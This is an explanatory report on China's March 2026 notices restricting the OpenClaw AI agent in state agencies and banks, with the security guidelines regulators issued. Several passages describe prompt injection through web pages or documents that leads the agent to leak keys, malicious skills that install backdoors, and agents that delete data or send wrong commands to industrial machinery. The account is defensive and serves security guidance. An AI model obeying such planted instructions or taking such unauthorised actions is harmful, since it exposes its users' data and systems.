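# China's March 2026 Restrictions on the OpenClaw AI Agent in Government and State Enterprises

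## OpenClaw, its spread in China and the bodies that regulate it

In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices that staff must not install OpenClaw on office computers or, in some cases, must get approval first. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer. The notices are unpublished. Anonymous sources described them in a Bloomberg report of 11 March, which Gordon cited in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026), and in fuller accounts such as The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. In the same weeks central bodies published security guidelines for the software, and city districts offered money to businesses that built on it.

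### How OpenClaw handles a request

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. The user chooses one from an AI company and connects it, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into steps, links to other software, and a memory.

Suppose an office worker texts the agent from her phone, asking it to find last month's electricity bill in her email and enter the amount in a budget spreadsheet. Her message travels through a chat app, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or the Chinese office messenger Feishu, to the gateway, the OpenClaw process that links messaging apps, the language model and the computer's tools. The gateway runs continuously on her own machine or on a server she rents. It first checks the sender. By default, a stranger who messages the agent receives only a pairing code until the owner approves. The request then joins a queue, because each conversation runs one task at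 a time.

Next, OpenClaw assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available skills (add-on packages, explained below) and context files from the agent's folder, according to *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation. It adds the conversation so far and the new message, then sends everything to the language model, usually over the internet to the company that runs the model.

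The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured line naming a tool and what to do with it. Here the first tool call might be a search of the mailbox for the word "electricity". The model has no access to the mailbox, so OpenClaw's program on the computer runs the search and returns the results. Three more tool calls follow, to open the attachment, open the spreadsheet and write a number into a cell. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign firms, describes the same division of labour, in which the model does the reasoning while the local program opens browsers, calls outside services and reads and writes files. One text message can easily require five or six calls to the model, which affects the bill. By default, OpenClaw stops a run after 48 hours.

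Once the model returns a plain reply, the gateway delivers it to the chat app and saves a transcript on disk. The agent keeps information that should outlast the conversation in memory, which is a set of text files. OpenClaw's documentation describes one long-term file and dated daily notes, which the program loads when a new session starts. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the chat ends.

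OpenClaw runs only partly locally, although people often describe it as local. Transcripts, memory files, settings and the working folder stay on the machine that hosts the gateway. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains that prompts go to the model provider and that chat companies keep the messages on their own servers. Tool results go back to the model, so the prompts include whatever the agent has just read. In the example, the electricity bill leaves the computer. If the worker had asked for a summary of a customer's loan file, that file would have left too. A user can avoid sending prompts to a provider by running a model on her own hardware, though the chat traffic still passes through the chat company.

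Three more terms come up throughout the dispute over the software.

A skill is an add-on package that teaches OpenClaw a task. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the simplest skill is a folder holding one text file of instructions, but many also include scripts and reference files. Users download skills from ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills* tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

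According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the agent can run any command the operating system accepts, read and write files, use the network and, if the owner has connected a messaging account, send messages to anyone. By default it runs commands without asking first, which the developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It starts in a working folder but can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the owner turns on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands that is off by default. This setup is meant for one trusted person using a personal assistant. Computers in ministries and banks hold other people's data, and for company use the developers recommend a dedicated machine with separate accounts. The developers have revised the documentation since March 2026, so an installation from that month may have differed in detail.

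Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it obeys them. If a worker asks an agent to read an electricity bill, the model receives the request and the bill's text in the same prompt, and it may carry out a sentence in the bill that reads like an order. The attacker does not need to be able to message the agent. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" in the blog post announcing the software's present name.

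### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger is an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a company. He wrote the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project to relay WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, dates the first saved change to its code to 25 November. The assistant was soon called Clawd and the software Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's lawyers asked for a new name, and on 27 January 2026 the project became Moltbot, after the way lobsters shed their shells. It became OpenClaw on 30 January. Scammers used the confusion to launch a fake cryptocurrency named after Clawd, whose market value reached 16 million US dollars, according to the ADM+S Centre.

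The project's following grew very quickly on GitHub, the site where developers publish and share code. It had over 100,000 stars at its final renaming, 196,000 by mid-February and 247,000 on 2 March. A star is a bookmark that any registered user in the world can add, so these numbers track attention and don't show how many working installations there were, in China or elsewhere.

On 14 February Steinberger, the best-known person behind OpenClaw, announced that he was joining OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In the same post he promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the hire the next day and said the company would continue to support the project. When the notices went out in March, Steinberger was working for OpenAI and the foundation was still a plan.

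The foundation now exists as a US non-profit. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The foundation says donors do not own or direct the project. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, is also a partner and supplies full-time maintainers who work on security and stability, according to the announcement on OpenClaw's blog.

OpenClaw's licence probably mattered more for China than its ownership. The code is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Chinese companies could therefore build their own versions without asking permission, and neither Steinberger nor OpenAI could take back code already released.

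### The adoption wave in China

Chinese users took up OpenClaw in February 2026 and called using it "raising lobsters", after its mascot. Posts promised an assistant that would edit videos, answer customers, grade homework or trade shares around the clock. After Steinberger announced his move, the big cloud companies rushed to release their own versions, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

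Most reports mention a Friday afternoon in early March when nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers from its cloud unit installed OpenClaw on their laptops for free. Gordon mentions students, retirees and office workers in the queue. A similar line formed at the search company Baidu in Beijing on 11 March, the day of the Bloomberg report. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a press digest from a Georgetown University research group, reports that organisers held simultaneous installation events in three cities that same week.

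People queued because the installation is awkward. China Briefing estimates that it takes a non-technical user under an hour with technical guidance. Companies responded with easier ways to use the agent. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, JD.com and Baidu all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off within a few weeks. Users who did not want the agent on a home computer could rent a basic cloud server for 50 to 200 yuan a month (about 7 to 29 dollars). Tencent released WorkBuddy for the desktop, a one-click installer named QClaw, and a Clawbot inside WeChat that handles email, calendars and files from a chat window. Two Chinese AI start-ups also released versions, Moonshot with Kimi Claw and MiniMax with MaxClaw. Launches continued after the notices became public, and on 12 March the AI company SenseTime announced that it had connected its office assistant to OpenClaw.

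Individuals sold the same help. Engineers charged around 500 yuan (72 dollars) to come and install the agent, and soon others charged to remove it. Removal typically cost about 299 yuan on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, according to listings that Business Insider found and The Online Citizen described. Some sellers promised to delete leftover files and possible viruses. One post on the social network RedNote claimed that certain installers had made as much as 36,000 dollars in a few days, but a single post is weak evidence.

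Tencent installed OpenClaw for free partly because the agent calls a model repeatedly, and those calls bring in revenue. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent working through a task uses far more tokens than a person chatting. In a widely shared complaint translated by Global Voices, the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote that a cheap Chinese model cost 30 to 80 yuan a month, "barely enough to keep it alive". He put real work at tens or hundreds of yuan a day, and a top foreign model at several hundred. These are one user's estimates, but they suggest that whoever supplies the model and the server earns a steady income, and that Chinese users have a strong reason to pick a domestic model.

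According to Gordon, who relies on the bank HSBC, Chinese models overtook American ones in early February, measured by tokens used among the top nine models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many models. That was a month before the queues in Shenzhen, so the Chinese craze for OpenClaw came too late to explain the change, though OpenClaw users outside China may have contributed. Global Voices credits OpenClaw with the rise of Chinese models generally, but it dates the crossover to March, which is doubtful.

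Enthusiasm began to fade within about a month. Users found the agent expensive and hard to instruct, and some reported mass deletions of email or leaks of private information. State-funded media called the excitement overblown. Official warnings about malicious skills and prompt injection pushed many people towards the Chinese versions, which they thought were safer.

### Who can order and who can advise

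Several Chinese bodies were involved with OpenClaw in these weeks, and their powers differ widely. A warning from one may not be binding, while another may be able to decide a whole company's use of OpenClaw with a phone call.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet and data regulator. It can fine companies and order apps off the market, and it doubles as the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, which gives its instructions weight inside government too.
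- CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, works under the CAC. It publishes alerts and coordinates the response to attacks. Its alerts are advice.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and the software industry and can give orders to companies in both. It also runs a national vulnerability database, the NVDB, which collects reports of software flaws and issues warnings. The NVDB published one about badly configured OpenClaw installations in early February, a month before the notices.
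- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) represents the state as owner of roughly a hundred large companies in fields such as oil, power and telecoms. It can instruct them much as a controlling shareholder would. The biggest state banks fall outside its remit.
- The People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversees payment systems and sets rules on data and technology for the financial business it supervises. A separate financial regulator handles most day-to-day supervision of banks.
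- City and district governments can instruct their own offices but have no say over what a ministry or a national bank installs. What they do control is local money, office space and housing, and districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered all of these to OpenClaw developers.

All of them work under "AI Plus", a national policy of spreading AI through the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025. One of its goals is for AI agents and smart devices to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan released in early March 2026 reaffirmed the policy, along with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Within about two weeks, some state-owned enterprises could have received both this plan, which favours AI agents, and a notice against installing OpenClaw, the most popular agent.

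## What the March 2026 notices told state agencies and banks

What a Chinese official or bank clerk could do with OpenClaw after the notices depended on the employer. Some staff could not install it at all, others had to ask first, and at least one agency only advised against it. Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg's report of 11 March 2026, which the Indian news site ThePrint reprinted as ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's sources described four instructions:

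- Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, should not install OpenClaw on office devices.
- Several recipients had to tell their superiors about any related apps they had already installed, for a security check and possible removal.
- Certain employees, including some at state banks and government agencies, could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the employer's network.
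- Under other notices, staff could use OpenClaw if they got approval first.

One person told Bloomberg that the ban also reached the families of military personnel.

The second instruction suggests that whoever wrote it expected OpenClaw to be on state computers already. Neither the instruction nor Bloomberg's report makes clear what "related apps" covers. The phrase could easily include Chinese versions such as Tencent's QClaw, in which case a bank clerk could not have avoided the restriction by switching to a domestic product.

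The rule on phones applied only to those connected to the employer's network, where a misbehaving agent might reach other machines. An employee who kept her phone on mobile data seems to fall outside it. ThePrint left this condition out of the summary above its copy of the article, writing only that OpenClaw is banned on office computers and personal phones.

### How good the evidence is

Reuters' first brief on the story, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026), summarised a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not immediately verify. A fuller Reuters article, also dated 11 March, cited two sources of its own. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said the agency had not banned the software outright but had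 warned staff about the risks and advised them not to install it.

Two newsrooms have sources for the notices, and one source was describing their own workplace. This is fairly good evidence that notices went out, but much weaker evidence of their exact terms. All the sources were anonymous, and the same people may have spoken to both newsrooms. Neither newsroom printed the text of a notice or named a bank or ministry that had received one. The claim about military families comes from one person, and Reuters did not repeat it.

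MIIT and SASAC did not immediately reply to questions from either newsroom. Readers can infer little from this, because the articles appeared within hours and Chinese ministries often don't answer foreign reporters' questions.

Later accounts add little. The Online Citizen described "internal notices" the next day, again citing people familiar with the matter. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, states without qualification that OpenClaw was banned for state-owned enterprises, but offers no new source.

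### Who issued them

Nobody has publicly established who issued the internal notices. Bloomberg referred to "Chinese authorities", and the Reuters source to "regulators". In *AI bot hype in China*, the German technology site Heise reported that CNCERT advised authorities, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices. But Heise seems to have combined its two sources, a public CNCERT notice on WeChat and Bloomberg's report. CNCERT did publish a warning about OpenClaw in the same week, though that doesn't show that it issued the internal notices.

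The list of recipients is a better clue to who sent the notices. SASAC has no authority over the largest state banks, and the financial regulators have none over a ministry's computers. The military's own chain of command covers soldiers and anyone who receives instructions through them. If Bloomberg's sources were all correct, none of these bodies could have sent every notice on its ordinary authority.

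That leaves two explanations. Several bodies may have written their own notices within a few days of each other, perhaps because the public warnings alarmed them all. Or a central body, such as the Party's cyberspace commission or the state secrets administration, may have given a general instruction that each organisation passed down in its own words. The timing fits the second slightly better, and the differences between the notices' terms fit both.

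A similar order in August 2026 shows that the secrecy was not unusual. ChinaTechNews's *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, told some state-linked bodies to uninstall a version of Windows 10 made for government use. That order was also unpublished, and it was also reported by anonymous sources who gave data security as the stated reason. The sources on Windows named the ministry responsible, but those on OpenClaw did not, so attributing both orders to the same ministry would be a guess.

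### Which notices were bans

Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* uses "bans" in the headline and "warned" in the first sentence, and each word describes part of what happened.

"Ban" is accurate for the employees who could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on phones using the company network, and for the staff of state-owned enterprises whom regulators told not to deploy it. A notice that required prior approval was less strict, since an IT department could still set up a test machine if someone judged the risk and signed the form. At one agency, Reuters found only advice against using OpenClaw, although a junior official may well treat such advice from superiors as a ban.

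The number of workplaces in each group is unknown. Reuters said it was unclear how widespread the ban was and whether it would end government use of OpenClaw altogether. Days earlier, state media had reported that Shenzhen's Futian district had used the software to build an agent for civil servants. In the week before the notices became public, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended.

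Neither account lists private companies or ordinary citizens among the recipients. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association published safety advice for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*), which suggests that individuals were still allowed to run OpenClaw. A bank clerk who could not install the program at work could therefore, in most cases, have used it at home. The exceptions are people covered by the claimed rule for military families and staff at the state-owned enterprises where, according to Reuters, the instruction covered personal devices.

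### Universities and trust companies

Chinese universities issued instructions about OpenClaw at the same time, and some of these are public. They are the closest available texts to what Chinese institutions told their staff, though they may be milder than anything sent to a ministry.

Two of the notices do not ban OpenClaw. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research university in Beijing, issued a checklist titled *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (roughly, "checking for network security risks from OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents"). It has users test whether the gateway can be reached from the campus network, turn on a login token of at least 32 random characters, and run the agent under an account with few privileges. Users must not let OpenClaw store or process university passwords or classified research data. Shanghai Jianqiao University, a private university, issued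 *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("tips for the safe use of OpenClaw agent software"), which is closer to the approach of the agency in the Reuters account. It advised people not to install OpenClaw on their main work device and to isolate it if they used it elsewhere. Neither notice is dated.

Other universities seem to have been stricter. *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, an article on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, lists five notices from 9 to 11 March:

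| University | Date | Terms of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Central China Normal University | 9 March | No installation on office servers; checks for exposed installations |
| Zhuhai College of Science and Technology | 10 March | Total ban on campus; immediate removal, deletion of data and scans for violations |
| Anhui Normal University | 10 March | No deployment unless essential; ban on campus devices that handle sensitive data |
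| Jiangsu Normal University | 11 March | Use only in an isolated virtual machine or in the cloud |
| Wuhan University of Science and Technology | 11 March | Ban on internal-network equipment; approval before any use |

The article is a weak source. It dates OpenClaw's launch to January 2026, two months late, and its headline calls all of these notices bans, although Jiangsu Normal allowed some use. Still, the terms it reports range from removal to approval, much like those in the notices Bloomberg reported.

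Two universities in Hong Kong also issued warnings. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* told users to treat the risks with serious caution and cited a statement from the city's privacy commissioner. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University went further and told people not to use OpenClaw on university machines, where all software needs a security check first, or to use such agents on their own devices to handle university data. Hong Kong has its own legal system and privacy regulator, and both universities gave ordinary IT reasons, so an institution could decide to keep OpenClaw off its machines without an order from Beijing.

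Restrictions in finance were still appearing seven months later. Several trust companies, which manage money for wealthy clients and businesses, have forbidden staff to upload internal files to AI agents, according to *【信报】信托业紧急“封杀”AI智能体* (2026), an industry news digest that the portal Sina (新浪网) carried on 9 October. The companies' ban covers all AI agents, but it does not necessarily stop staff from installing one. The digest also mentions a regulator's warning about OpenClaw. None of these accounts mentions securities brokers.

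### The legal footing

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentions a law, and without the text of a notice nobody can tell which one it relied on. The restrictions hardly needed a new law, because an agency or bank owns its computers and can decide what runs on them. Several existing laws also require it to keep control of its software, and give regulators grounds to step in if it does not.

The strictest relevant law is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in 2024. Article 31 forbids anyone to store or process state secrets on equipment that is not cleared for them, or to connect classified systems to the internet without the required protection. An official who used OpenClaw on a classified document would normally break the law with the first request, because the text would go to the model company, and can face discipline even if it leaks no further. The revised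 law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", unclassified material that would do some harm if it got out, which includes a good deal of ordinary office paperwork.

Most computers in a bank branch hold no state secrets. The main statute for these is the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, with amendments effective from January 2026. It requires every network operator to follow a graded protection scheme, in which more important systems need stricter controls. Operators must write internal security rules, put someone in charge, guard against intrusion and keep network logs for at least six months. The closest thing to a rule on software approval is in GB/T 22239-2019, the national standard that assessors use for the scheme. It requires operators to install only the components and applications that a system needs. A general-purpose agent that an employee downloaded out of curiosity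 would probably not meet that requirement.

The State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure are probably the best fit for a regulator's order to a bank. They cover important systems in finance, energy, telecoms, e-government and other fields where a failure could seriously harm national security or the public. The authority responsible for each field must inspect these systems regularly and make sure operators fix the hazards it finds. It could treat OpenClaw as a hazard and tell every operator in the field to look for it, which is roughly what Bloomberg's sources described. However, the regulations apply only to systems that the authorities have designated, and some of a bank's office laptops may not be part of a designated system.

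Article 40 of the 2021 Data Security Law also requires state agencies to get strict approval before hiring an outside party to store or process government data, and to supervise the contractor afterward. It is debatable whether an employee who connects OpenClaw to a model company has "hired" that company. A cautious legal department would probably assume so and require approval first, as some of the notices did.

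Party rules have a similar effect. Measures that the Party leadership adopted in 2017 make the head of each Party committee chiefly responsible for cybersecurity in that organisation. State banks and state-owned enterprises have such committees, and the person who would answer for a leak often also decides whether staff may use a new tool. SASAC also has rules from 2010 on protecting trade secrets at the companies it oversees, and these cover computers and office equipment.

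All of this supports an order about office machines, but there is less support for controlling private devices. An employer can refuse to let a phone onto its network unless the owner removes certain software, which covers the rule Bloomberg described. A rule about personal devices that never touch the network, as the Reuters source may have meant, would have to be based on employment terms or the secrecy duties of particular staff. An instruction to military families would be even harder to justify. The secrets law leaves the armed forces' secrecy rules to the Central Military Commission, which commands the forces, but a soldier's spouse is usually a civilian. If such an instruction existed, it may have been a request that service members were expected to pass on to their families.

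### Share prices, compliance and later changes

Investors reacted to the report, but the available prices cover too short a period to show much about its effect. Tencent gave up most of its gain for the day, and MiniMax, the start-up behind MaxClaw, lost all of its gain and traded more than 1 per cent lower, according to the Bloomberg text in ThePrint. These are probably mid-session prices, since the copy in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 2.38 p.m. in Hong Kong, when the exchange was still open.

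MiniMax's fall was tiny compared with its earlier gains. Its shares had risen nearly 640 per cent since their listing two months earlier, and the company was worth about 49 billion dollars, more than Baidu. Shareholders may have reasoned that private customers, whom the notices did not restrict, mattered more to the company than ministries did, but such a small move in a volatile share is weak evidence for any explanation.

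Even less is known about compliance. Bloomberg's sources described an instruction to report existing installations, but did not say how many staff reported them or how many copies were removed. The paid removal services on Xianyu were selling to private users, so they are not evidence of whether agencies and banks complied.

Installation counts are also weak evidence of compliance with the notices, because they do not separate state computers from private ones. In mid-March, just after the notices, China had 85,000 active instances and the United States had 48,900, according to figures from the security company SecurityScorecard that CFR quotes. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reported for the news site Semafor that the United States had overtaken China by the start of September. Capelouto attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of setting up the software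 and the cost of tokens.

Tencent's decision to close QClaw on 24 December 2026 has a similar explanation. *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes users who tried the agent once and left it idle, and says Tencent preferred to put its money into WorkBuddy, which businesses will pay for. The article lists security worries among the reasons users lost interest in such agents, but does not attribute the closure to any government order.

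Official policy on agents has since become more encouraging. In early May, the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) issued joint opinions that promote the safe deployment of AI agents and describe nineteen kinds of use, according to CFR. A general policy would not cancel a bank's internal rule about one program, and the trust companies' restrictions suggest that parts of the financial industry were still cautious in October. It is unclear whether the March notices remain in force.

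## The security guidelines Chinese bodies issued for OpenClaw

Outsiders know about the March notices only through anonymous sources, but the guidelines are public. At least five Chinese bodies published advice on OpenClaw between early February and late March 2026, all of it for people who would keep using the software. The advice was not binding, but a company that ignored a public warning and then lost customer data would have had trouble showing that it had met its duties under the Cybersecurity Law.

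### The first two warnings

MIIT issued the first warning on 5 February, six days after the software took the name OpenClaw. It said that some installations carried "high security risks" because of default or poor settings, according to Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026). Attackers could break into such systems or steal data from them. *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, the Indonesian outlet VOI's version of the story, also reports that the ministry criticized weak settings and asked for stricter precautions.

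By 10 March the main cloud platforms all offered one-click installation, as CNCERT noted that evening in its *关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026) ("risk alert on the secure use of OpenClaw"). The alert was for organisations and individual users alike. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, translated CNCERT's verdict on the default security settings as "extremely fragile". An attacker who found one way in could easily take full control of the system. CNCERT described four dangers:

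- Hidden instructions in a web page could lead the agent to give away the keys stored on a user's system (prompt injection).
- The agent could misunderstand its owner and delete email or important production data.
- Malicious skills could steal keys or install a backdoor, leaving the device under an attacker's control.
- Attackers could exploit flaws in OpenClaw's own code, several of which were already public. In finance or energy, such an attack could expose trade secrets or shut down a whole business system.

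CNCERT wrote that serious risks had already appeared, but it named no victims and counted no incidents.

It advised users to keep the management port off the public internet, put a login in front of it, and run OpenClaw in a container, a packaged environment that limits what a program can reach. Users should also keep complete logs, install patches, and avoid storing keys in plain text in environment variables. They should install add-ons only from trusted sources, verify their signatures, and turn off automatic updates, presumably because a harmless add-on can turn malicious in a later version. Of these measures, the container does the most to limit mistaken deletions, while logs only show the owner afterwards what the agent deleted.

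### Six dos and six don'ts

The NVDB published more practical advice on 11 March, after consulting agent providers, security companies and the operators of platforms that collect reports of software flaws. The full text is in 人民日报's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), from the Party newspaper People's Daily. It begins with four settings in which people use OpenClaw:

- **Office work.** A company connects the agent to its management systems to analyse data, process documents or help with accounts. A bad skill could let an attacker in, and the attacker could then move through the internal network to other systems and databases. The NVDB wants the agent on a separate part of the network, tested before use and given few permissions, with full logs for auditors. Staff must not use unapproved agents on the internal network.
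- **Software development and IT operations.** The agent writes and runs code, inspects equipment or backs up settings. It could run commands that nobody authorised, or leak passwords and a map of the network. The NVDB advises against installing it directly on live systems. It recommends a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a sandbox, no administrator rights, a blocklist of dangerous commands and human approval for important operations.
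- **Personal assistance.** The owner sends messages to an agent on a home machine, which organises personal information and runs errands. With too many permissions it could read or delete any file, and prompt injection could even hand control of it to an attacker. Owners should open only the folders the agent needs, encrypt their keys and personal data, and block dangerous commands or require a second confirmation.
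- **Financial trading.** The agent collects market data and places orders. Someone could plant false information in its memory and cause bad trades, or steal the account's credentials. In an extreme case the agent could keep placing orders with nothing to stop it. The NVDB asks for human review and a circuit breaker, an emergency stop that halts trading.

The twelve points come next, in six pairs. The NVDB did not say which risk each point addresses, but for most of them it is obvious from its descriptions of the four settings.

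| Subject | Do | Don't | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Download the latest stable version from official channels and turn on update reminders; back up data before updating and check afterwards that the patch works | Use third-party copies or old versions | Known flaws and tampered copies |
| Internet exposure | Check regularly whether the public internet can reach the agent, and take it offline at once if so | Expose it to the internet; where access is essential, use an encrypted channel, limit who can connect and require strong authentication | Strangers finding the agent and taking it over |
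| Permissions | Grant only what a task needs; require confirmation before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings; preferably use a container or virtual machine | Install it from an administrator account | A mistake or an attack spreading to the whole machine |
| Skills | Choose ClawHub skills carefully and read their code first | Use any skill that asks the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password | Malicious code that steals keys or opens a backdoor |
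| Web content and deception | Use a browser sandbox and web filters and turn on logging; if anything looks suspicious, disconnect the gateway and reset passwords | Visit unknown websites, click on strange links or read untrusted documents | Prompt injection and browser hijacking |
| Upkeep | Patch regularly, follow warnings from OpenClaw and the NVDB, and use security tools and antivirus software | Turn off detailed logging | New flaws, and attacks that nobody can trace |

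The first pair responds to a particular threat. OpenClaw Eco's *MIIT NVDB Warns Against Fake OpenClaw Download Sites and Malware-Infected Installers*, a thin source, describes a separate NVDB warning that attackers had built convincing fake download sites and installers that secretly loaded malware. Shanghai Jianqiao University also warned that strangers paid to install OpenClaw could plant a backdoor during installation, a danger missing from the twelve points.

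In the sixth pair, the NVDB lists Party and government bodies among the users who can protect their agents with security tools. So on the day Bloomberg reported the notices, a ministry's database was publishing advice for government offices that ran OpenClaw. For office networks, the advice ruled out only unapproved agents. It fits the notices that allowed OpenClaw with approval much better than those that banned installation. This suggests the NVDB either did not know of a general ban or did not think there was one.

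Some of the twelve points, such as leaving the logs on, are easy to follow. The rule against untrusted documents is much harder because people use agents largely to read things they have not yet read themselves.

### Stricter advice for factories

On 12 March the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a research institute under MIIT, warned industrial companies about the agent in its *关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) ("risk warning on the use of OpenClaw in industry"). It said companies were starting to use OpenClaw in design, production and maintenance. The centre warned that an agent on an operator's workstation might ignore the operator and send wrong commands to the machinery, which could halt a production line, break equipment or cause an accident. The agent might also misread a request and publish confidential process data on the internet. Attackers could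 also take over an exposed agent through one of its 80-odd known flaws and use it to explore the rest of the company's network.

The centre described these as possibilities and cited no factory where they had happened. Its advice was still the strictest of the published texts. It said companies should in principle deny OpenClaw any system-level permissions and avoid letting it run commands, with exceptions requiring a security assessment, approval and continuous monitoring. It also said the agent should run in an isolated zone with no direct connection to the industrial control network, and remote users should connect only through a controlled route such as a company VPN.

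OpenClaw does much of its work by running commands, so a company that followed the first of these rules would lose much of the product's function. The warning calls its measures suggestions but words several as prohibitions. It also refers companies to the NVDB's twelve points and to MIIT's existing rules and guidelines on industrial networks, some of which may bind a company even where the warning does not.

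### What the police and the central bank added

On 13 March, the National Network and Information Security Information Centre, part of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, issued a warning for users in general. The text appears in state broadcaster 央视新闻's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026).

This was the only March warning that gave many figures. The centre counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations on the internet worldwide and about 23,000 in China, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai and a few wealthy or populous provinces. The Chinese figure is just over a quarter of the 85,000 that SecurityScorecard found at about the same time, so the two must have counted different things. The centre also reported that 258 flaws had been disclosed over OpenClaw's lifetime. Of 82 recent ones, it rated 12 critical and 21 high, and it judged most of them fairly easy to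 exploit.

The police warning described OpenClaw as accepting connections from any address by default, with no login. Shanghai Jianqiao University attributed the open address to older versions, so a person who had just installed the newest release was perhaps safer than the warning suggests.

The centre's figures on skills are more useful. It found malicious code in 336 of 3,016 skills on ClawHub, which it gave as 10.8 per cent, though the correct figure is 11.1. It also found that about 2.9 per cent of skills fetch instructions from an outside server while they run, which undermines part of the NVDB's advice. A user can read such a skill's code and find nothing wrong, and its author can later change what the agent does.

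Four of the centre's five recommendations repeat earlier advice to update promptly, keep the agent on a local or internal network, be careful with add-ons and use strong passwords. The fifth is to let the agent run only commands on an approved list. This is stricter than the blocklist that the NVDB proposed for IT operations, because an attacker can get past a blocklist with any harmful command it omits.

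The People's Bank of China also made a statement on AI in finance in general, which does not by itself bind banks. The central bank's binding measures on data security, in force since June 2025, require the institutions it supervises to classify their data and control who can use it. The NVDB's section on financial trading gave more specific instructions about OpenClaw.

### The practice guide of 22 March

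CNCERT followed up on 22 March with a guide it wrote with the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body. The guide was also advisory, but it made separate recommendations for four groups. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* carries a summary by the state news agency Xinhua.

The new guide advises ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, rather than on their everyday work computer. It also advises them to keep the software up to date, to run it without administrator rights, and to avoid storing or processing private or sensitive data in it. This goes well beyond CNCERT's alert of 10 March, which told people how to make an installation harder to attack, because following the new guide would also leave little for an attacker to steal.

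The guide asks cloud providers to assess the security of the servers they rent out, strengthen their basic protections, build in security tools, and guard against tampered components and data leaks. These measures may well matter more than the advice to users, because people who rent a server with OpenClaw preinstalled usually keep the provider's settings. One careful provider can therefore protect thousands of customers who haven't read any guidelines.

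Newsgd and Cui both mention separate practices for enterprises and developers but don't describe them. Other official texts give details for these groups. For companies, the NVDB's section on office work covers approval, a separate network, testing before use and logs. For developers, its section on IT operations covers sandboxes, limits on commands and human approval.

The guide's warning about work computers was part of its advice to ordinary users and concerned the machine a person uses every day. An IT department that set up a separate, approved computer for the agent would have followed both the guide and the NVDB.

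### Trials and later warnings

Buyers could not tell from the guidelines which agents were safe. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another research institute under MIIT, planned to start trials of agents' trustworthiness in late March. CAICT does not license software, so it could recommend agents that did well but could not take those that did poorly off the market. A technical standard based on the trials would normally be voluntary too, unless a regulation or contract required it.

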